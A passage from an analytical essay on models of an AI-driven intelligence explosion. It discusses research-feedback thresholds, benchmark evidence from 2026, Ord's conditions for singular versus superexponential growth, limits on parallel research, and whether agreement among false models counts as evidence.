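They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled every year. Data on past models suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. At 15%, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency also double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

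The observed gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

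This conclusion depends on the estimates used. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, *r* becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which a gain of 9% exceeds. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

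Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the rate of gain. If the first eight points had made staff only 20% more productive and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

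Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a related possibility, in which AI agents are like orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. Progress could also speed up on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind.

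### Measuring research taste

Neither the AI Futures Model nor Cunningham and colleagues' calculation had a direct measurement of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project had inferred it from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other skills, and Cunningham and colleagues had left taste for future work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provided a measurement. It gave AI systems eight research problems and a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. Each system chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent carried them out for every system. On each problem, the benchmark compares the system with the best attempt by a human expert using the same budget and coding agent.

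The strongest system, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading systems, this efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. However, the quality of the final results, measured against the experts, doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Whether taste is improving faster therefore depends on which measure is more relevant to real research.

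Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into both models. In the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026, this raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The starting 51% is higher than Lifland's 38% partly because the two developers chose different inputs, so the difference does not measure how much the evidence changed between December and August.

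In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better taste adds a second source of feedback because it makes experiments more productive. With this added feedback, if AI directs all the research and none of the budget goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range for how much a more capable AI researcher is worth. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough as the last human researchers leave, with little warning.

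Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their benchmark uses small problems that are easy to score, and it does not test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two systems they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. If further progress requires new components, the recent trend may not last.

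### What the 2026 evidence can distinguish

AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the same figures, Anthropic's best model as of April 2026 made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. By August, as noted earlier, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

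These numbers describe what goes into research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace as progress gets harder. Much of the evidence also comes from researchers at companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how the research budget is split between capital and labour. These figures would show more directly how far AI has replaced people, but not how much faster progress has become.

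Epoch's index measures results more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn report how quickly taste doubled, both over time and per point on the index, and dividing one rate by the other shows how fast the index rose. For the systems they tested, it rose about 13 points a year before December 2025 and about 18 points a year afterwards. That is a little over a third faster, but both rates are uncertain enough that the pace may not have changed. More compute and staff could also explain part of any increase.

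We can compare this with the Full Takeoff Model's task formula if we roughly assume that Anthropic's 26% corresponds to the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The formula then implies that cognitive work would increase by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. If compute limits research as in the table above, research effort would increase by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. A rise of a third in the pace of progress is near the top of the lower range and just below the higher one. The smallest of these gains would be hard to distinguish from no rise at all.

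The evidence counts most clearly against models in which partial automation has a large, immediate effect, such as the one behind *AI 2027*. It fits models in which weak links or compute shortages hold back early gains, including the AI Futures Model. It can't yet distinguish a gradual speed-up from one that comes mainly at the end, because both predict modest gains when AI does about a quarter of the work.

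Forecasters surveyed in 2025 also considered a large acceleration unlikely in the near term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

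The early speed-up claim remains unresolved, since people still do much of the research and the pace has not clearly doubled. A stricter test will be possible if AI's share of the research passes one half. If the index were still rising at about its 2025 rate by then, this would count against Davidson's more generous assumptions, but a jump could still come when AI takes over the last tasks.

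## Changing the form of the feedback loop

Most of the models discussed so far describe progress after full automation with a power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the basic model, *p* equals 1 + λ − β, so it exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does. Different parameter values change *p*, and extra mechanisms change the conditions under which it exceeds 1. But as long as the equation is a power law, the acceleration claim and the singularity claim are either both true or both false.

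*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which AI never takes over research completely, but the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero. Progress accelerates if two kinds of returns both exceed 1. Capability returns measure how quickly research enables AI to do more of the tasks, and efficiency returns measure how quickly research lets the same hardware do more work on tasks that AI can already do. The paper's central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns and 1.07 for efficiency returns, and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

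Tadepalli notes that the same two conditions make AI progress infinite at a finite date. The 49% is therefore the probability of singular growth as well as of acceleration, even though the data behind it cover only a few years of ordinary progress. To find out whether acceleration leads to singular growth only because of the power law, we have to try a different functional form.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

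Ord starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where *f* is any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of software quality. Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually rises above every fixed level. A power law with *p* above 1 meets this condition, but so does

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, but more and more slowly as *A* grows. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, and it never reaches infinity. The path on which the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months roughly follows this equation, because the number of doublings completed is a logarithm of *A*.

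To tell the two kinds of superexponential growth apart, Ord uses what he calls the blow-up condition. Provided that *f* is always positive, growth is singular if and only if

∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity, is finite.

At level *A*, software improves at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). The integral adds up these times over all levels to give the time needed to reach infinity. That total is finite only if software passes through the higher levels quickly enough.

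If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its doubling times shrink too slowly to have a finite total. With A(log A)², the *n*th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*, so the total is finite. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes less than 20 months.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec came across this boundary by weakening his own assumptions. He first supposed that computers produce new knowledge and that computing power grows exponentially with the total stock of knowledge. This gave a singularity, but he thought the assumption "surely too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried slower relationships. The model still gave a singularity when computing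 power grew as the square of knowledge, but growth became exponential when computing power was proportional to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) examined cases between these two in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If the exponent in the power law is 1 + 1/*n*, the singularity comes at time *n*, so an exponent of 1.01 only delays it to time 100. Multiplying *x* by 1 + log *x* instead gives doubly exponential growth with no singularity, but squaring that factor restores it.

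A logarithm like this could arise if researchers benefited slightly from one another's work. In Ord's example, *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ord mentions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Tadepalli's definition of an explosion excludes this kind of growth. It requires that each 1% increase in *A* raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage in the long run. With *A* log *A*, the growth rate keeps rising, but each 1% increase in *A* raises it by a smaller percentage than the last.

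If the equation is smooth, the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find can push growth out of it. For example, if *A* log *A* becomes *A*^0.99 log *A*, growth eventually drops below exponential. Ord would have considered the zone a minor curiosity if he had not also questioned whether the feedback loop is smooth.

### Feedback in separate generations

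In a differential equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the loudspeaker can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is usually short enough to ignore, whereas a step in AI development can last months or years.

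To represent these steps, Ord replaces the differential equation with

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where *n* counts completed generations. If every generation takes the same time, no choice of *f* can produce a singularity. Only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

With f(A) = A², for example, the smooth equation starting from 2 reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If growth happens in separate generations instead, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is superexponential, but every value is finite. The values also stay finite at all times if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

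If generation times shrink towards zero, however, infinitely many generations might fit into a finite period. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact conditions. Growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never exceeds a fixed level, however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

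Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the *n*th generation takes time 1/*n* and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, it takes time 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Only the second case is singular, because only its generation times have a finite sum.

A singularity can have little to do with speed, as a numerical example of these cases shows. If the first generation takes one month and *A* starts at 1, then in the first case *A* has 620 digits after four generations, or just over two months. In the second, a billion generations are complete after about 19 months, but they have raised *A* by only about 21. *A* becomes infinite after roughly 100 months.

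The theorem also shows why doubling times can mislead when growth comes in steps. If each generation takes a year and the gains grow quickly enough, there may be one doubling in the first year, ten in the fifth and a thousand in the tenth. The average time per doubling then falls towards zero, but infinitely many doublings would still take infinitely many years. Shrinking doubling times indicate superexponential growth, but singular growth also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

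### Faster researchers and more researchers

The example in which computing speed doubles after 2 years, then 1 year, then half a year meets both of Ord's conditions, because the generation times add up to a finite total and speed increases without limit.

That example simplifies the smooth equations in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Solomonoff's model, the cost of computing halves every four years as long as only people work on it. A fixed annual budget buys AI computer scientists, who join the human ones, and the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the combined community. The community's growth rate is then a power law with *p* = 2, plus a constant, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget.

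The date at which Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on the budget. He calculated that it would take about 11 years if each year's spending initially bought AI equal to a tenth of the human community, and about 21.5 years with a tenth of that budget. He saw the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

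In the simplified example, researchers think faster, which directly shortens the time between generations. In Solomonoff's own model, the number of researchers grows instead, and a larger team doesn't necessarily finish each step sooner. If progress comes in separate generations, his model keeps its singularity only if extra researchers shorten the generations as effectively as extra speed does.

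A singularity can occur even if thinking speed does not double in every generation. As Ord recounts, Moravec found that the speed of the *n*th generation only needs to grow somewhat faster than *n*. Suppose the first generation takes 2 years. If the *n*th is *n*² times as fast, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If the *n*th is only *n* times as fast, the first thousand take about 15 years, and the total time grows without limit as more generations follow.

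This is a much weaker requirement than endless doubling, but every part of the work must still become arbitrarily fast. If designing a chip takes a few hours and building the factory for it takes a year, each generation will take at least a year however fast the design becomes. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, though some can fall by a large factor.

Some feedback loops are already very short. An AI system might need only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process might take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

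### A worked example with a shortest generation

GovAI's example from earlier can illustrate how a minimum generation time affects the five claims. In that example, software quality first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For illustration, we assume that each doubling is one generation and that no generation can take less than a month. The one-month minimum is invented.

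The first six generations take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The seventh would take about 0.9 months, but the minimum keeps it and all later generations at one month. The singularity at month 19 disappears, and growth becomes exponential.

A third version fixes every generation at 4.5 months but lets the gains grow. Software quality, A, starts at 1, and each generation adds A^1.39 to it, using the same exponent as before. The table gives the rounded month by which each version completes a given number of doublings.

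| Doublings completed | Smooth equation | Generations shrink to one month | 4.5-month generations with growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 23 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| 12 | 18 | 21 | 32 |
| 30 | 19 | 39 | 41 |
| 40 | 19 | 49 | 45 |
| 100 | 19 | 109 | 59 |

The one-month minimum doubling time adds only about a month to the first nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold improvement. After that, the pace stays at 4.5 times its starting level. This is enough for the compression claim if we count only software progress, because three years of progress at the starting pace is eight doublings, which fit into the 11 months from month 8 to month 19. Ten years of progress is about 27 doublings, which can't fit into one year because the model never completes more than 12 in that time.

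The result is less favourable under Forethought's method of counting, which equates three years of AI progress with six years of software progress, or 16 doublings. Generations would have to shrink to about three weeks to fit 16 doublings into a year.

A minimum generation time also limits the benefit of the initial speed-up from automation, which contributed a lot to Forethought's results. With an eightfold speed-up, the first generation would take about half a month if there were no minimum. With a one-month minimum and one doubling per generation, any speed-up beyond a factor of 4.5 has no further effect.

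These limits depend on how much each generation adds. In the version with growing gains, generations never get shorter, but the 12 months before the eleventh generation arrives contain 37 doublings, or about 14 years of software progress. Both compression thresholds can therefore be met even if generation time never changes.

The condition for acceleration is more robust to the change of form than the singularity is. With a fixed generation time, the percentage gain per generation is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises exactly when λ exceeds β, which means *r* is above 1, the same threshold as in the smooth equation. But if each generation brings one doubling and progress can accelerate only through shorter generations, acceleration ends when generation time reaches its minimum.

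The singularity claim fails in both versions with separate generations, even though *r* is 1.39 throughout. It lacks representational robustness because it depends on treating feedback as instantaneous or on generation times that shrink towards zero. Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity is the default once models include separate generations.

### How many researchers can work at once

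The version with growing gains also has a problem. In its thirteenth generation, software improves more than four-billion-fold in 4.5 months. For that to happen, the huge number of AI researchers available by then would have to do an enormous amount of research without waiting for one another's results.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He imagines trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory worked better.

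In the basic growth equation, every doubling of the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same factor, even if λ is below 1, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which includes the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them at the same time.

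Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each sequence of computations. Second, researchers need to choose different projects, learn from one another and combine their findings, and only a limited number can do this productively at any one time.

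No amount of hardware could avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with current technology would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The outcome depends on how quickly technology raises the ceiling on useful research effort. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

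1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs. It does not hold progress back, and the usual result stands.
2. The ceiling rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

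Adding a ceiling to GovAI's example illustrates these cases. Suppose the ceiling limits research from the start and is proportional to A^*q*, so it doubles *q* times each time software quality doubles. If *q* is at most 1, the growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^(λ*q*−β). With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the results are as follows.

| Rise in the ceiling when software quality doubles | Result if the first doubling takes 4.5 months |
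|---|---|
| 100% (q = 1) | Infinite after about 19 months |
| 74% (q = 0.8) | Infinite after about 61 months |
| 65% (q ≈ 0.72) | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |

If the ceiling rises by less than 65%, progress slows. *r*, in the sense of λ/β, is the same in every row. In smooth equations with this ceiling, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration but no longer sufficient.

Existing estimates of *r* cannot settle the matter, because they come from a period when, Trammell thinks, a lack of research inputs was usually the more important constraint. Past growth in AI research may therefore be weak evidence about a ceiling that matters only when the number of researchers grows extremely quickly.

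Automated researchers might also be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Solomonoff went further, arguing in an afterword to his essay that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could communicate far better than separate scientists can. Trammell accepts that switching from people to AI could cause a large jump in the number of researchers who can work together, but points out that this number would still have a finite limit.

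The ceiling also applies only to speeding up research by adding more researchers. AI systems could get better at choosing experiments, for example. Developers might also make them more varied in how they think than any human team, although Trammell says copies of today's systems are much less varied and tend to share the same biases. For reasons like these, he still expects automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to the usual evidence for one, and especially to forecasts of when it will happen.

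Trammell suggests an experiment that could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see whether that size changes.

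Keeping the period fixed matters because a group that worked for longer would also exhaust the easiest improvements. Its progress could then slow because new ideas were harder to find, and this could be mistaken for a limit on working in parallel. A clear result would still describe only one small problem, but it would show whether better tools raise the ceiling quickly or slowly.

### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

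Besides limits on how fast AI can improve, there may be limits on how good it can get, and Ord lists several. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some events would remain unpredictable. Well before AI reasons perfectly, progress might end at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or the limits of the available training data. It might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started the process.

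Different takeoffs could therefore end at very different levels. An intelligence explosion need not continue until AI is close to perfectly rational, though some discussions assume it must.

The mathematical form of a ceiling also affects how long progress accelerates on the way to it. With median inputs, the steady fall of *r* in Forethought's simulation ends acceleration within the first two of eleven orders of magnitude. A common alternative is the logistic form, which multiplies the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where *K* is the ceiling. This factor has almost no effect until *A* is close to *K*, so with the same inputs, progress would keep accelerating for almost ten of the eleven orders of magnitude, and its pace would nearly triple over that range.

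Both forms have the same ceiling and start with the same *r*. Modellers who agree on how good software can eventually become may therefore disagree about whether progress accelerates for most of the way to that ceiling or only at the beginning.

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe a plausible takeoff in phases. At first, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generations become shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, AI approaches its ceiling and progress levels off.

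In the example with a one-month minimum, the superexponential phase after full automation lasts about 15 months. An equation with a singularity would describe those months perfectly but not the period after them. Ord assumes that each generation improves AI by a constant proportion. If that proportion grew or shrank, the phases would have different shapes, although there could still be a clear change when generations reached their minimum length.

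This sequence can be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. A competitor three months behind the leader would then be behind by as much progress as used to take two and a half years, which could encourage a winner-takes-all race. Each new release could also be a larger jump, so society would have less opportunity to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

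### What early measurements can reveal

Both the blow-up condition and the Singularity Theorem depend on what happens all the way to infinity. Ord therefore concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out singular growth, including measurements of how strongly progress responds to better AI.

Suppose an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. A modeller who assumes a power law would infer that a singularity is coming. But if the growth rate continued to rise by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where *t* is the time in months, and would never become infinite.

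Early detection is even harder in the worked example. The smooth equation and the version with a one-month minimum give identical results for the first six doublings, which take 15 months. Even perfect measurements of software quality over that period could not distinguish the two, although the smooth equation reaches infinity less than four months later.

Real measurements are also noisy, and small differences matter a great deal near the boundary between kinds of growth. Ord still thinks a more than proportional response to better AI is some evidence for an explosion, and a less than proportional response is some evidence against one. He recommends combining this with evidence about how the response is changing and how far generation times could fall.

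Generation times would be particularly useful, because companies can examine what keeps these times from falling further. In the example, AI developers at month 15 could ask whether the next training run and its tests could take less than a month, which they cannot learn from the curve of past progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the initial training of new models and the later stage in which they learn from tasks with checkable answers.

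## When agreement among false models is evidence

In several takeoff models, progress accelerates after full automation if returns to research effort are above 1, though some of them require further conditions. These models contradict one another, and each is false in some respect. Philosophers of science disagree about whether agreement among such models gives us reason to believe anything about the world.

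### Orzack and Sober's objection

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) argues that the value of agreement depends on what we know about the models. If one model in the set is true, whatever they all imply is true, even if nobody knows which one it is. If all of them are false, it is unclear why their agreement should matter, because several false models can imply the same false conclusion.

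Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. People live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone is content with a third of their neighbours being from their own group, the board ends up divided into separate neighbourhoods. Another version lets people look beyond the adjacent squares. Suppose some result holds however far they look. We could conclude that it is true of a real city only if we had reason to think that one of these versions was the correct model of that city.

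The same applies to takeoff. Suppose we knew that Whitfill and Wu's model was correct and that *r* was above 1. Suppose we also knew that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was above 1, but not by how much. Progress eventually accelerates for every such value of σ, so we could predict acceleration without measuring σ more precisely. The agreement among versions of the model with different values of σ above 1 would be conclusive, because they would cover every remaining possibility. If σ were really 0.5, their agreement would not be evidence of acceleration.

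Nobody claims that any takeoff model is completely correct, so takeoff belongs with Orzack and Sober's second case. They also questioned what it means to call models "independent". A model with σ = 0.5 and one with σ = 2 cannot both be true, so they are not logically independent. They are not statistically independent either, because anyone who learns that one growth equation produces acceleration will expect similar equations to produce it too. Orzack and Sober warned that agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks". *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

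### The robust theorem for takeoff

Weisberg responded that the product of robustness analysis is a conditional, the robust theorem, and not the result itself. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, summarises his procedure in four steps, which we can apply to takeoff:

1. Check whether the models share a result. Here it is that progress accelerates after full automation.
2. Find the mechanism they have in common. Here, research improves AI, and better AI does more research.
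3. State the conditional that connects them.
4. Look for conditions that break the connection.

The robust theorem for takeoff is then:

*Other things equal, if AI systems add to research labour in proportion to their quality, and the returns to that labour exceed the growing difficulty of finding ideas, AI progress accelerates.*

The fourth step shows that "other things equal" has to cover several conditions. Labour must be able to replace any input that stays fixed, such as compute. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once must rise fast enough. New generations of AI must either arrive sooner or bring larger gains, and software must still be well short of its limit.

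Agreement among models supports this conditional, but it is not evidence that the "if" part is true. Each modeller assumes that AI adds to research labour and either chooses a value for *r* or takes one from data. More models that accelerate when *r* is above 1 would therefore not help us determine whether *r* is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the "if" part has a 50% chance of being true and that acceleration has a 90% chance of following if it is. Then the chance of acceleration by this route is 45%. If new models made us certain that acceleration would follow when the "if" part is true, that chance would rise to only 50%. If better data instead raised the chance of the "if" part to 80%, the chance of acceleration by this route would rise to 72%.

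Weisberg holds that agreement among models helps to identify a robust theorem but does not confirm it. Within the models, the result follows mathematically from the mechanism. The theorem also needs what he calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that justifies using a mathematical framework for this kind of subject. For the Volterra Principle, this would be evidence that equations like those in the models can describe how populations grow and shrink.

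On this account, the mathematical support for the takeoff theorem is strong. In the basic equation, acceleration follows algebraically from an *r* above 1, so trying more values of λ and β adds nothing to the proof. The framework itself has much less support, because economists developed it for human research and nobody has tested it on research labour that grows as fast as automation might allow.

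Harris finds the idea of low-level confirmation too unclear and distinguishes two claims that a robust theorem can express. The first is that every model of a certain class that contains the mechanism gives the result. The second is that the mechanism produces the result in the real world. Robustness analysis can support the first claim, but inferring the second from it takes a further argument, and most of the later dispute is about whether anyone has found such an argument.

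### Checking for artefacts

In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend an argument they first made in 2010. The argument depends on distinguishing assumptions by their purpose.

| Type of assumption | Purpose | Example from takeoff models |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Describes the mechanism of interest | Better AI adds to research labour |
| Galilean | Leaves out a factor that may have an effect | Compute is never scarce |
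| Tractability | Makes the mathematics manageable | Growth follows a smooth power law |

If modellers replace one false tractability assumption with another and the result still follows, it probably does not depend on either assumption. We can then be more confident that it comes from the mechanism.

Kuorikoski and colleagues give the example of a model of where industries locate. In the model, firms cluster together when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and companies have a lot of market power. This result holds whether transport costs rise linearly with distance or part of each shipment "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Neither assumption is accurate, but Kuorikoski and colleagues count them as independent simply because there is no reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way.

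In models of takeoff, some changes to the form of the equation, such as replacing the power law with *A* log *A*, remove the singularity but preserve the acceleration. By this argument, we should be more confident that the feedback loop causes the acceleration, and suspect that the singularity is an artefact of the mathematics.

The result for compute has a different status because Whitfill and Wu got it by adding a real factor that the basic equation leaves out. With that factor included, acceleration disappeared when σ was below 1. Under the 2010 argument, this kind of failure shows that the outcome depends on an empirical question, here how well labour can replace compute, and does not discredit the mechanism.

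Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that agreement among models is no substitute for data. Agreement increases confidence only if the substantial assumptions are at least reasonably realistic. It is realistic to suppose that better AI can do more research, but less certain that research labour rises in proportion to AI quality.

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova raised two objections to the 2010 argument. The first is that modellers never remove every false assumption, so the result might depend on one that remains. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that by this standard no model could represent anything, and even a model of gravity with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would fail to represent gravity.

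This is a good reply to the demand that every assumption be true, but it does not establish when modellers have replaced enough assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova discuss, for example, the ecologist Henry Horn's model of how forests change. Horn checked what happened if new trees did not immediately replace dead ones, but left other false assumptions in place. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that a single check is not enough, and say that confidence in a result should grow as it survives more checks.

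Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's second objection is that models are rarely independent, because modellers choose alternative assumptions from the same standard toolbox. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that two assumptions from one toolbox are not independent evidence. They propose that other scientists with different knowledge and skills try to overturn the result.

This objection applies strongly to takeoff models, because most of them start from Jones's growth equation. Changing λ or adding an input leaves most of that equation unchanged. Ord's separate generations and Trammell's limit on parallel work are more informative tests because they change how research effort turns into progress.

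Harris adds that it can be hard to tell Galilean assumptions from tractability assumptions. Volterra's assumption that predators never get full looks like a harmless omission, but if the theorem depends on it, the theorem does not describe any real predator. Similarly, in the basic takeoff equation, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. If acceleration depended on this, the theorem would not apply to any real research.

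### Assigning credit and blame

Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, argues that comparing models can change how strongly existing data support a result, even though it produces no new data. Suppose a model makes one prediction that turns out to be correct and another that nobody can check yet. The correct prediction supports the unchecked one only if both depend on the same assumptions, and at first nobody may know whether they do.

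Suppose a model makes two predictions, one confirmed and one unchecked. If modellers replace an assumption and both predictions still follow, neither depends on that assumption. The confirmed prediction is then stronger evidence for the remaining assumptions, and so for the unchecked prediction. After enough replacements, the shared mechanism may be the only possible source of both predictions.

Lehtinen applies this to the climate models in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models matched past global temperatures but underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice was melting. They all predicted substantial future warming. According to Lehtinen, this agreement alone was no evidence for the prediction, because the assumptions behind it might also have caused the error about the ice.

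By the panel's 2013 report, a quarter of the models got the extent of the ice right. Such a model can help locate the earlier models' mistake. If it keeps the greenhouse mechanism and still predicts warming, the earlier models probably went wrong in some auxiliary assumption, such as how they represented ice. The evidence from past temperatures can then support the warming prediction, and the error about the ice need not count against it.

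Agreement among models can also lower confidence in a shared result. If the result depends on the assumptions behind a failed prediction, and not on those behind successful ones, then showing that it is robust links it more closely to the failure.

On Lehtinen's account, the takeoff theorem has little support so far. The theorem would need a successful prediction that depended on the feedback loop, and there is no clear example of one from takeoff models.

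The evidence from 2026 counts against the model behind *AI 2027*, however, and that failure needs explaining. The model's successor keeps the feedback loop and still allows a fast takeoff, so the mistake could be in how the old model treated partial automation. That would explain the failure without faulting the robust theorem, but it wouldn't be evidence for the theorem. Better evidence would be a model that correctly predicted, in advance, how much AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

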